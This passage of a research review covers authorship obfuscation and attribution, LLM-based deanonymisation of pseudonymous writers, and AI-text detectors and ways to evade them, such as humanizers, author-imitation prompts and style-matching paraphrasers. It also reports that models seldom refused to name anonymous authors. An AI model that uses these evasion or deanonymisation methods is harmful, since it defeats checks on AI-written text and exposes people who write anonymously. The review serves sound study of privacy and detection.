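Retraining undoes Mutant-X because the search fits its edits closely to one attributor. Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation*, measured how well such disguises transfer, meaning how often they also fool attributors not used to make them. They used essays from the 2012 experiment, in groups of five authors, and tested each disguised essay on 11 attributors. They also tried a remedy that Mutant-X's developers had suggested, letting the search finish all its rounds instead of stopping at the first success.

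When a support vector machine guided the disguising, 93.7% of the disguised essays evaded attribution by that same machine, but only 1.6% evaded attribution by a random forest that used the same features. The two attributors gave the most weight to different features. The forest's top five included the letter "a", the digit 1 and the word "had", while the support vector machine's top five were "by", "and", "was", "in" and "that". Edits aimed at one set can leave the other almost unchanged.

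Haroon and colleagues' remedy was to guide the search with an ensemble of ten attributors that vote. Each was a support vector machine that used only 30 randomly chosen features. An edit has to affect many parts of a writer's style to change the majority vote. In the table, the average over the other ten attributors is calculated from their results.

| Guide for Mutant-X | Fooled the same kind of attributor | Fooled the other ten, on average | METEOR |
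|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 93.7% | 10.7% | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 28.2% | 21.1% | 0.42 |
| Ensemble | 71.9% | 34.6% | 0.36 |

The 93.7% figure comes from testing against the same machine that guided the search, while the forest and the ensemble were tested against retrained copies of themselves. The ensemble's rewrites transferred best, but they differed more from the originals, and about two thirds still failed to fool the average attributor. The real effect may be even smaller, because the measure counts every wrong attribution, including any that a weak attributor would have made without the disguise.

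Imitation transfers even worse than obfuscation. Gröndahl and Asokan built an obfuscator, ParChoice, that generates many paraphrases of a sentence and picks the one that a practice attributor scores as closest to the target's style. They tried to make each of five bloggers pass for each of the other four, 20 pairings in all. Most sentences passed as the target's in 15 pairings when the practice attributor was the same neural network that classified the results, but in only one when a different kind of network classified them. Avoiding recognition was easier, and the same rewrites still lowered the second network's accuracy by 28 points.

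Disguises can transfer well to attributors they were not built against. *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild* (2021) describes a word-replacement method that pushed attributors' performance below chance without access to the attributors or their training data. Those attributors inferred sensitive facts about a writer rather than the writer's identity, and such inferences may be easier to disrupt.

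### Who can practise on whom

The experiments so far differ in what each side knows and who can respond to whom. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this kind of contest as a game between a spammer and the operator of a spam filter. The spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets through and loses one for each word added to it, so adding more than 20 words is never worthwhile. The operator gains one point for each message sorted correctly, loses one for each spam message let through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message blocked.

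The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. The spammer's best move is to add the most innocent-looking words until the total falls below the filter's threshold. In a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer added these words and all 481 afterwards.

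Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipates the spammer's changes. For each incoming message, it identifies the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into this one, and counts their probabilities towards the chance that the message is spam. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164. The new filter's success depended on knowing the spammer's options and costs, much as Bob's depends on knowing Alice's program.

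Obfuscators like Mutant-X need a copy of Bob's attributor, or something close to it, to practise on. Gröndahl and Asokan point out that if Alice can approximate Bob's attributor well enough for this, he can approximate hers, run the same obfuscator and train on the output. In a test with two bloggers, ParChoice lowered a neural network's average accuracy from 91% to 44%, and adversarial training brought it back to 90%.

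Alice can avoid this by choosing paraphrases at random, which leaves Bob no practice attributor to copy. When Gröndahl and Asokan trained the network on randomly chosen paraphrases, its accuracy on them fell from 82% to 43%. They suggest that varied paraphrases blur each author's habits. That would explain a fall to 50%, the accuracy of guessing between two people, but hardly a fall below it, so the experiment needs repeating. The result also doesn't help Alice much, because Bob can keep his original attributor, which still identified the author of 82% of the randomly paraphrased sentences.

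### A payoff table for Alice and Bob

The bloggers' results can serve as Alice's chances of being identified. Suppose she gains 100 points if she stays unidentified and loses ten if she uses either obfuscator, because it takes time and some of her meaning is lost. Bob wants to identify the author as often as possible, and he can train on undisguised text alone or on undisguised text and the output of both obfuscators. The identification rates below come from Zhai and colleagues, but the point values are invented.

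| Alice's choice | Identified, undisguised training | Alice's payoff | Identified, mixed training | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 76.7% | 23.3 | 66.3% | 33.7 |
| Simplifier | 50.7% | 39.3 | 61.2% | 28.8 |
| Mutant-X | 44.3% | 45.7 | 68.8% | 21.2 |

If Bob trains on undisguised text, Alice does best with Mutant-X. Bob then does better with mixed training, against which Alice does best with no disguise. But if she stops disguising her writing, Bob does better with undisguised training, and Alice does best with Mutant-X again, so no pair of choices is stable.

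Dalvi and colleagues saw the same thing when they ran their game for many rounds. The filter learned to discount the innocent words that the spammer had been adding, so the spammer stopped using them. The filter then stopped discounting those words, and they became useful to the spammer again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

The cycle depends on how much of a burden disguise is for Alice. If the burden were less than about five points, she would use the simplifier even against mixed training, and neither side would gain by changing. If it were more than about 32, she would never disguise her writing. A language model that rewrites a letter fluently in seconds reduces the burden, which favours disguise even if the model hides her no better than the older programs.

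The table also leaves out timing. Alice can't change her letter after sending it, but Bob can keep it and train a new attributor later. If he works out which program she used and trains only on its output, her payoff is 21.4 with the simplifier and 14.3 with Mutant-X. Either disguise then leaves her worse off than writing normally, which would give her 23.3.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit and Hong, 2021) describes the same imbalance for photographs. Some people alter their pictures before posting them so that face-recognition systems trained on the pictures will later fail to recognise their faces. They use tools such as Fawkes, which has been downloaded more than 500,000 times. But an altered picture has to fool every future system, including those that learn from the alterations, and a company that has already collected it can wait for better technology.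 The paper concludes that there will be no arms race, because people cannot change the pictures a company already has.

A spammer is in a better position than Alice because the filter has to judge each message when it arrives, and the spammer can change the next one. A student who can run an essay through the school's AI-text detector before submitting it has the same advantage, because they can keep rewriting until it passes. But if the school keeps the essay and checks it again with a later detector, the student is in Alice's position.

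### How far the contest has settled

If an obfuscator is known and doesn't change, anyone trying to identify the author can run it and train an attributor on its output. The evidence is fairly consistent that this adversarial training recovers most of the lost accuracy, at least when the author is on a short list of candidates. The two main studies both found this, using different obfuscators, attributors and lengths of text. Neither tested cases where the author might not be on the list.

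New obfuscators keep some of their effect, but the studies don't establish how much. The best evidence comes from the two cases in which Zhai and colleagues tested a wrong guess about the obfuscator. Training helped against one program and did nothing against the other. Bob can also try to undo the edits, and Bevendorff and colleagues tested an attack of this kind against their own trigram search. A spell-checker can reverse deliberate misspellings, though it also removes the author's genuine ones, which are useful evidence. Paraphrases are much harder to reverse, because many different originals could have produced the same one.

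Language models make it harder to say what counts as a known program. Bob can obtain the same model as Alice, but he may not know what she asked it to do or how many times she repeated the request. Khan and colleagues found that attributors can still learn from a model's rewrites. But when Nguyen and colleagues set models that hid authors against models that imitated them, the hiding models tended to do better. No equivalent of Zhai and colleagues' table shows what happens with current models when Bob trains on the wrong model or prompt.

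Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratory contests, in which researchers choose both sides' tools and then hold them fixed. Even in PAN's 2018 evaluation by Potthast and colleagues, the two sides did not keep adapting to each other's results. In 2020, Mahmood and colleagues knew of no real use of automatic obfuscators, so nobody could check whether people choose the programs that researchers study, combine them, or correct the output by hand. AI-generated text now offers a better test, because companies sell tools that rewrite it to get past detectors, and both they and the detector makers update their products.

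## What still identifies a writer after rewriting or a change of topic

A person or program that disguises a text changes its wording but has to keep what it says, so any clue in the content survives. Alice's letter might describe a meeting that only six people attended, or repeat a complaint she has been making for years. If she writes about something else, those clues disappear, but many of her habits of wording remain.

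Style and content overlap, since a specialist's vocabulary belongs to both. A workable test is to count a clue as content if a faithful paraphrase would have to keep it. A paraphrase could drop Alice's semicolons, but it would have to keep the expertise she shows, the sources she cites and the opinions she holds.

### When a writer moves to another site

Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, measured how well style alone identifies a writer across sites. They collected writing by people who had openly linked a blog or a Reddit account to their Twitter account, removed links and hashtags, and grouped the text into 500-word documents. A classifier using a large version of the Writeprints features identified the author of 83.5% of documents when trained on the same site, but only 34.3% when trained on a different site. Topic explains only part of this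 drop. Twitter also limited posts to 140 characters at the time, so people dropped or abbreviated words.

Keeping only the features that change least between sites made attribution less accurate. With ten candidate writers, a classifier trained on blogs correctly attributed 37.6% of Twitter documents using all of its roughly 20,000 features, but only 31.2% using the 1,000 that had shifted least. The features that best distinguish writers also tend to change most between sites. Using function words alone did not solve the problem of attribution across sites either.

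Overdorf and Greenstadt also improved accuracy by adding Twitter documents by unrelated people to the training set, which taught the classifier how tweets differ from blog posts in general. Averaging the classifier's probabilities over several documents from the same account helped too. Such methods raised accuracy across sites to as much as 70%.

People who link their accounts openly aren't hiding, so the team also tested three accounts whose owners had been anonymous at the time. The table shows how often the classifier picked the right person from ten candidates. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

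| Anonymous account | Real author | Plain classifier | With averaging | With added training documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Steve Jobs, a parody blog | Daniel Lyons | 70% | 100% | 87% |
| Invisible Obama, a parody Twitter account | Ian Schafer | 3% | 0% | 22% |
| Claire North, a novelist's Twitter account | Catherine Webb | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Three cases are too few to establish how often an assumed persona works, but they show a limit of averaging. With averaging, the classifier was right about Lyons every time, but it had already attributed most of his individual documents to him. It had attributed most of Schafer's to someone else, and averaging removed the few correct answers.

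### One writer among 100,000

Those experiments used at most 50 candidates, but *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) used 100,000. Narayanan writes in *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) that the team reduced each blog post to about 1,200 measurements and avoided any that depended much on topic. The only words it counted were function words.

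In the main test, the team removed three posts from a blog and tried to match them to the rest of it. The program's first guess was correct 20% of the time, compared with 0.001% for random guessing. Accuracy was about 7.5% with one post and 25% with ten. Posts from the same blog share an audience and a tone, so the team also found about 2,000 pairs of blogs, each pair written by one person, and tried to match one blog to the other. Accuracy fell to about 12%.

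The 88% error rate in the harder test understates the risk to anonymity, because the program could also estimate its confidence in each answer. When it answered only if its confidence was fairly high, more than half of its answers were right, and it still identified 6% of authors, about half as many as before. In the easier test, the right author was among the top 20 guesses 35% of the time. An investigator could examine those 20 for clues that the program ignored, such as where the writer seems to live. A weak match on style can therefore be useful if it shortens the list enough for somebody to check the content.

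### Identifying people by what they say

Language models can now do that checking. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum. A model first summarised what each person had revealed about themselves. For each LinkedIn profile, a search then found the 100 accounts whose summaries were closest in meaning. One model picked the most likely match or declined to answer, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave a confidence score.

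With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. The search without the models' reasoning found 4.4%, and an older method that compared lists of employers, cities, programming languages and similar attributes found 0.1%. Disguising the style of the posts would probably have made little difference, because the system compares summaries of people's lives, which leave out most of the original wording.

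Facts about a person narrow a search quickly. Suppose three unrelated facts are each true of one account in 50. The first reduces 89,000 accounts to 1,780, the second to about 36, and the third to fewer than one on average. This helps explain why adding candidates did little to protect people. When Lermen and colleagues increased the pool from 1,000 accounts to 89,000, the share found at 90% precision fell only from 68% to 55%.

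Opinions about films can identify people in the same way. In another test, the system tried to match 9,781 Reddit users' comments in a large film forum to their comments in smaller ones, using only the films they mentioned and their opinions of those films. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more.

The Hacker News figures probably overstate how identifiable people are when they are trying to hide. Everyone in that test had linked their account to LinkedIn, and the team then used a model to remove names and links. Somebody who wants to stay anonymous would presumably reveal less. But Lermen and colleagues also gave a web-searching agent interviews with 33 scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. By the team's own judgement, the agent correctly identified nine of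 the scientists.

The experiment can't support their estimate that a version of the system could still find 9% of matches at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had an account to find. That would require no more than about one false match per million people without an account. The team tested 5,000 such people, so even if none of them produced a false match, the true false-match rate could be as high as 0.06%, which would lower precision to about 1.5%.

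### Naming a writer from a single text

In the experiments by Desai and colleagues, the models had no candidate list or web access, so everything they knew about a writer came from their training. The anonymous conference reviews were 15,136 reports by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020. Only one member of the team, who had been a programme chair of that conference, handled them. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed 55% of the reviews correctly, Opus 5.5 49%, Gemini 4 Argon 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. These figures count a name as correct if it differs only slightly from the reviewer's, and Fable's falls to 50% if the name has to match exactly.

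Someone trying to identify a reviewer could do better by using the list ICML publishes of most of its reviewers. With that list in the prompt, Fable's accuracy on 2,000 of the reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, and it covered only 84% of the reviews, so Fable was right about 90% of the time when the reviewer was on it.

Content helps identify a writer. Of 1,559 public reviews from other fields, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, and Fable named the reviewer for 80% of those and 17% of the rest. A test with 34 recent papers was meant to separate knowledge of a topic from recognition of the writing. Opus named an author for 12% of the papers when it saw only five keywords and had to suggest two researchers who work on the problem. It named an author for 53% when it saw the title and abstract, and for 76% when it read the whole text and had to say who wrote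 it. Desai and colleagues conclude that topic alone is not enough. However, the gain from reading the full text may not come from style, because a full paper also contains references, datasets and methods that point to a particular research group.

The explanations that models give suggest that the models use both kinds of evidence. Fable identified one reviewer for a Nature journal from a self-description as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", a specialist view of the link between income and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. In the ICML reviews, Fable was right more often when its explanation mentioned prior work or technical reasoning, and less often when it mentioned layout and structure. An explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but this pattern fits the result for self-citations.

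Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable named the authors of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of stories over 4,000 words. Each group had only about 30 stories, and the longer stories may have had better-known authors.

The model's familiarity with the writer matters more. Desai and colleagues showed each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable correctly attributed none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, Opus's ratings were a better predictor of which accounts it could identify (AUC 0.89) than how much the user had posted in that forum over the past year (AUC 0.78). More reasoning helped most with people who were slightly familiar to the model. Fable's accuracy on slightly familiar Reddit accounts rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest,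 while its accuracy on very familiar accounts stayed at about 90%.

Fable's more confident answers were usually right, so guessing famous names when unsure can't fully explain why it did better on famous people.

The models seldom refused to name people. Through the providers' programming interfaces, even Fable and Opus, which refused most often, did so for fewer than 2% of texts. Counting replies that the author was anonymous, Fable gave no name for 6.9% of texts. Most of its written refusals and anonymous answers did not mention privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person. Fable refused much more often in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where it gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the programming interface. The difference must come from how the product is set up rather than from what the model can do.

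### What paraphrasing removes

Desai and colleagues then asked Argon to disguise the author's style in each text without changing the meaning. Argon rewrote each text twice, and Opus and Argon tried to name the authors. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

| Texts | Attributor | Before | After | Accuracy remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
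| Private reviews | Both | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| Public reviews | Both | 21–24% | 15% | about two thirds |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% | 62% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% | 69% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% | 85% |
| Papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% | 90% |

After rewriting, the accuracy of identifying writers fell by almost two thirds for the private reviews, which are a separate collection from the ICML ones, and by a tenth for the papers. The most likely reason is that researchers choose their own problems and methods and build on their own earlier work, all of which a faithful rewrite has to keep. Reviewers write about somebody else's paper, so much of what distinguishes their reports is how they phrase and organise their criticism, which a rewrite can change. Stories are closer to papers, since a rewrite keeps the author's plot and themes.

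The collections also differ in ways unrelated to style. A paper usually has several authors, and naming any of them counted as correct. There were only 120 papers, so Opus's loss amounts to about four of them. The 398 private reviews came from six people, and two senior researchers wrote about two thirds of the ordinary ones, so the drop may depend heavily on how recognisable those two researchers' phrasing is. Rewriting some of the 15,136 ICML reviews would be a much better test.

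Opus could usually still identify writers it knew very well after their stories were rewritten. It named the writer of 32 of the 34 original stories, and of an average of 27.5 after the rewrites.

The models identified the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of the public reviews that Pangram had flagged as AI-generated. They did so for 15% of Argon's paraphrases of public reviews, so a change of wording probably explains only part of why the flagged reviews were so hard to attribute.

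A model may have supplied the criticisms as well as the wording, leaving little of the reviewer's expertise to recognise. Reviewers who rely on AI may also be less well known, and so harder to identify however they write. The prompt also asked for a human author, which is a poor fit for a text that a model wrote. Comparing flagged and unflagged reviews by the same people would remove the differences between reviewers. Asking those people to write their own notes and then have a model word them would help separate the effect of losing their style from that of losing their content.

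### How weak evidence adds up

Most of these figures are for a single text, but people who write under a pseudonym usually leave many texts. Suppose a program scores how well a message matches a suspect's style and has an AUC of 0.6, meaning that a message by the suspect scores higher than one by somebody else only 60% of the time.

Now suppose that the scores follow a bell curve for messages by the suspect, and another of the same width for messages by other people. Let d be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of one score, so:

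AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.6 corresponds to d = 0.36, so the two curves mostly overlap.

Averaging the scores of n messages leaves the distance between the curves unchanged but makes both curves narrower. If the errors in the scores are independent, the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √n, so d grows by the same factor. For 50 messages, d becomes 0.36 × 7.07, or about 2.53, and the AUC rises to 0.96.

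The errors are rarely independent, though. If all 50 messages are about tax law, and the suspect also writes about tax law, each score may be too high for the same reason, and averaging can't remove an error that the messages share. If any two scores by the same writer have a correlation of r, then:

d for n messages = d for one message × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r))

With r = 0.1, the fraction is 50 ÷ 5.9, or about 8.5, so the 50 messages provide only as much evidence as eight or nine independent ones. The AUC is then 0.77. The table shows how the AUC grows with the number of messages.

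| Messages | Independent | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 200 | over 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

With a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of messages would provide no more information than ten independent ones. Messages on different subjects or from different sites are therefore more useful than a larger number of similar ones, as long as the program still works on those subjects and sites.

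The gap between 0.96 and 0.77 is larger in practice than it looks. At a threshold that wrongly matches 1% of other people, 50 independent messages would identify the suspect 58% of the time. If the messages had a correlation of 0.1, they would do so only 10% of the time, compared with about 2% for a single message.

In practice, evidence of authorship builds up quickly. Weerasinghe, Singh and Greenstadt linked Reddit accounts by the style of 40 comments with an AUC of 0.95. By the formulas above, that result would follow either from independent comments with an AUC of 0.60 each or from comments with an AUC of 0.72 each and a correlation of 0.1. Measuring the AUC with different numbers of comments would show which case is closer to the truth, because correlated evidence levels off sooner.

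### Rewriting a whole account

A disguise that works on one text may fail when an attribution program can combine 50 by the same writer. If the disguise lowers the program's AUC on single messages from 0.60 to 0.55, it halves the program's advantage over guessing, but 50 independent messages would still give an AUC of 0.81. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) points out that nearly all obfuscators treat each text separately. It cites an experiment by Bao and Carpuat in which an attribution program put the right Reddit user among its top eight guesses 2% of the time from one undisguised comment and 93% of the time from 16.

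Their own system, AAST, chooses the disguises for a whole set of posts together. A language model first restates each post in less specific terms, then writes several new versions from the restatement. The system discards the half that are closest in style to the original. It divides the account's posts into two bundles, and for each post it picks the version that gives the lowest score:

score = α × similarity to the same person's other bundle − (1 − α) × similarity to the closest bundles by other people

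The weight α sets the balance between the two aims. Suppose α is 0.5, and one version makes the bundle 0.8 similar to the writer's other bundle and 0.6 similar to other people's. Its score is 0.1. A version with similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 scores −0.05, so the system chooses it. If several versions score almost equally well, the system chooses the one that shares the fewest short runs of characters with the writer's other bundle.

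AAST is meant to bring the two bell curves in the derivation together. Averaging more messages narrows the curves but can't separate them if their centres coincide.

Ma and colleagues tested AAST on 250 Reddit users and 250 bloggers, with up to 16 posts in each bundle. They report that as the bundles grew, AAST made accounts harder to link than JAMDEC and another recent obfuscator did, while keeping the posts' meaning and fluency. They also rewrote journalists' tweets and gave the attacker the same journalists' news articles for comparison. This test is harder because AAST had no access to the articles when it selected its rewrites.

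The less specific restatement should also remove some content clues, but it makes posts that depend on details less useful. Someone asking for advice about a debt can leave out the name of the town, but probably not the kind of debt. The method also works best before anything is published. A person who has posted for years can disguise the next 16 posts, but these can still be compared with the old ones, and language models trained on the old posts may already be able to identify the writer.

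## Detecting AI-generated text that has been edited or paraphrased

An AI-text detector treats language models as an author with a recognisable style, and the comparison with human authors holds up fairly well. When Desai and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to explain their verdicts, the explanations included habits that a stylometrist might also list. Hedged assertions suggested AI prose, stories with an explicitly stated moral suggested AI ideas, and precise technical detail suggested a human.

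Detector companies can generate as many samples of a model's writing as they need, but the models whose text they need to detect keep changing. Pangram said in May 2026 that its detector had been labelling text from newly released models as human until an update fixed this. GPTZero says its detector often recognises text from new models without an update.

PAN used to run competitions in hiding who wrote a text, and now runs one in detecting AI text, called Voight-Kampff. The competition's 2024 title described the task as authorship verification. *Unibuc* (2026) presents an entry to the 2025 round.

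### Measuring how likely the words are

Like the smoothness test for disguised text, a likelihood-based detector measures how probable the words are under a language model. It uses a stand-in for the model that may have written the text, and here too many likely words are suspicious, rather than too few. There is no equivalent test for human authorship, because nobody can calculate how likely a particular person was to write a given sentence.

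DetectGPT, from 2023, makes a finer comparison. It replaces some of the words with a model's suggestions, does this many times, and checks how much less likely the altered versions are:

score = log-probability of the text − average log-probability of the altered versions

Almost any change to a model's own text tends to make it less likely under that model. DetectGPT therefore scores a passage by how far its log-probability falls, on average, when it is altered. If a passage has a log-probability of −200 and the altered versions average −230, the score is 30, which suggests that a model chose the words. A human passage usually scores lower and might get a 5, because people choose words for reasons other than likelihood. According to *Survey on Plagiarism Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), DetectGPT raised the best AUC for detectors that need no training examples from 0.81 to 0.95.

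An unusual prompt can mislead a detector that treats predictable text as machine-written. If someone asks for a tax guide narrated by a lighthouse keeper, the result will contain improbable words even though a model wrote it. Binoculars (2024) uses two models to correct for this. It compares how improbable the text is under one model with how improbable the other model's predictions are, at each point, under that same model. An improbable word then counts for less where the next word was hard for any model to predict. *AdaDetectGPT* is closer to a trained detector because it learns from examples how best to turn the probabilities into a verdict.

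All of these methods depend on a stand-in model that predicts words much as the suspect model does. The strongest commercial models are closed, so an examiner usually has to use an open model as the stand-in, and the match gets worse as the stand-in ages.

### Learning from examples

A trained detector learns from labelled examples to tell human text from AI text, just as Bob's attributor learns to tell his staff apart. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network of this kind, although Epoch AI says the GPTZero product relies on likelihood. All ten authors worked at GPTZero when they did the research.

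The network's training collection contains more than 28 million documents, including 16 million news items. A collection this large can contain accidental differences between human and AI texts that mislead a network. In one set of scientific papers, the human texts were all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI texts had normal formatting. A network trained on these would have learned to recognise the formatting, much as an attributor can learn a writer's usual subject instead of their style. The GPTZero team looks for such differences and removes them before training.

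Pangram also trains a neural network. Pangram repeatedly searches for human texts that are hard for the network to classify as human and adds them to the training set. It credits this process, called hard-negative mining, with pushing false positives towards zero.

General-purpose language models can now do the same job when simply asked. Desai and colleagues tested 72 of them on a sample of 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, was 55% accurate at judging who wrote the prose, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% in November 2026. Newer models probably do better partly because they were trained on much more AI text. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31% of the text in filtered web data from August 2026.

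They also cite an adversarial benchmark that the testing company Vals AI published in September 2026. It found Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors. The benchmark used private writing samples, so the models are unlikely to have seen the texts in training.

General-purpose models can also be cheaper. At list prices, checking 1,000 documents of average length cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1.

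### Error rates on ordinary AI text

Adam and colleagues compared detectors on five kinds of text, with 1,000 human and 1,000 AI examples of each. Four commercial models from late 2025 wrote the AI texts. Each cell in the table gives the share of AI texts caught, then the false positive rate. These rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall, so they may be off by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points.

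| Texts | Binoculars | GPTZero | Pangram 3.1 | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 0% / 1% | 99.2% / 0.4% | 87.2% / 0% | 95.1% / 2.1% |
| Creative writing | 22.4% / 1% | 97.4% / 0% | 96.0% / 0% | 92.1% / 0.5% |
| Essays | 41.9% / 1% | 99.7% / 0.1% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 99.2% / 0.2% |
| Peer reviews | 1.8% / 1% | 99.7% / 0% | 97.2% / 0% | 94.9% / 1.9% |
| Product reviews | 1.2% / 1% | 98.3% / 0% | 88.8% / 0% | 82.6% / 1.8% |

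Binoculars did very badly, but the team ran it with two Llama 2 models from 2023. The result shows how poorly old models work as stand-ins for the newer ones that generated the text, and a newer pair might do better. The results for the three trained detectors are much closer to each other. GPTZero detected the most AI text overall, and Pangram wrongly flagged the fewest human texts. A GPTZero team chose the texts and wrote the prompts, so GPTZero's lead over the other two needs outside confirmation.

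In an audit from outside the industry, Jabarian and Imas (2025, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*) tested detectors on six genres, including news, novels and résumés. Pangram's error rates were near zero, while open-source detectors wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text.

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's figures for its July 2026 model: a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUC of 0.9916. These can't all describe the same test, because a detector with those error rates must have an AUC of at least 0.996. The reported AUC probably comes from a harder set of texts.

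Other teams have since tested Pangram 4. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran it on 20,100 web pages from a control period, so any flag was almost certainly an error. Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1 and general-purpose models on 36,427 documents. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested earlier versions of three commercial products on 495 passages that well-known authors published before 2022. The table compares these results with the company's own.

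| Detector and test | Human texts flagged | Ordinary AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4, company's test | 0.0041% | 99.66% |
| Pangram 4, web pages and benchmarks | 2 of 20,100 (0.01%) | 71% (non-English only) |
| Pangram 4.1, public benchmarks | 0 of 9,687 | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, public benchmarks | 1 of 9,687 (0.01%) | 97% |
| Pangram 3.3, well-known authors | 0 of 495 | 100% |
| GPTZero, well-known authors | 0 of 495 | 99% |
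| Originality.ai, well-known authors | 19 of 495 (4%) | over 99% |

The outside tests support Pangram's claim of very few false positives, at least for English prose of reasonable length, but they found more misses than the company did. The gap is widest in other languages, where Pangram 4 missed 29% of AI texts in one benchmark. eesel's *Pangram 4 review* (2026), by a customer, quotes Pangram's own miss rates as 5.3% for Urdu and 3.2% for Persian, and notes that texts under 50 words are out of scope. Originality.ai's problem in other languages is false positives. Its multilingual model wrongly flagged about 15% of human texts in GPTZero's test across 24 languages.

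The work by Desai and colleagues has ties to the industry. Among the coauthors, Bradley Emi works at Pangram, Jenna Russell also helped write the Pangram 4 report, and a third works at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. Pangram also gave the team credits to run its detector. In their test on recent news, the team used Pangram's classifications to decide which articles were human-written, so the test can't reveal mistakes that Pangram and the other models share.

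### Imitation, paraphrase and rewriting tools

Asking a model to imitate a particular author can help its text evade detectors. Epoch AI had three models write such imitations and, as a control, had the same model write about each topic from a short, plain prompt. Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai each missed at most two of the 297 plain pieces, but they missed 30 (10%), 32 (11%) and 53 (18%) of the imitations, respectively. Because the models and topics were the same, most of the difference must come from the imitation.

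The detectors missed 24% to 29% of imitated scientific writing but only 1% to 5% of imitated fiction. Scientific prose follows strict conventions, which may leave less room for a model's habits to show. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes labeled an imitation "mixed", and counting that label as a detection would lower their miss rates to 6% and 9%.

Companies also sell tools, often called humanizers, that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. Adam and colleagues collected 1,000 AI texts altered by paraphrasing or by one of nine humanizers. GPTZero detected 93.5% of them, Originality.ai 57.3% and Pangram 3.1 49.7%. The sample contained no human texts, so the study could not measure false positive rates, but each detector used its normal settings, as in the comparison of ordinary text.

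GPTZero was trained on output from the same nine services. Its lead therefore resembles the results of Zhai and colleagues when Bob trained on the obfuscator that had been used, and we can't infer from it how well GPTZero would do against a service missing from its training data. The experiment also didn't test a version of GPTZero without that training, so we can't tell how much the training helped.

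Pangram's successive versions give a rough idea of how well updates can restore detection. The company said that version 3.3 caught twice as many commercially rewritten texts as its predecessor. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake...* (2026), the company reports that Pangram 4 catches 98.83% of rewritten texts across 13 tools. Doubling a detection rate of about 50% would bring it close to 100%. But the figures come from different texts and tools, Pangram 4 is a much larger model, and no outside test has confirmed the 98.83% figure.

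Training a detector to catch rewritten text can make it flag more human writing. Pangram reported this problem with an earlier version of its detector. Several internal models caught rewritten text almost perfectly but flagged more human writing, so the company did not release them. Adam and colleagues also note that adversarial training can make a detector worse on ordinary text. A rewriting tool can therefore evade detection either because its output looks human or because it resembles some human writing so closely that the company won't risk flagging it.

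Some detectors also look for signs of paraphrasing. GPTZero, for example, has a separate label for AI text that a tool has paraphrased. This label is more useful to a school than a label of "AI" alone, because a student who runs an essay through a paraphrasing tool probably meant to hide something.

*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* tested detectors that learn a style from only a few examples. These detectors still recognised machine text after several kinds of attack that had defeated standard detectors, including training a model to avoid detection. However, a paraphraser trained both to avoid detection and to match particular human styles evaded every detector in the study. This fits Epoch AI's finding that imitating a specific person hid AI authorship much better than a plain prompt did.

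### The theoretical limit and the reply to it

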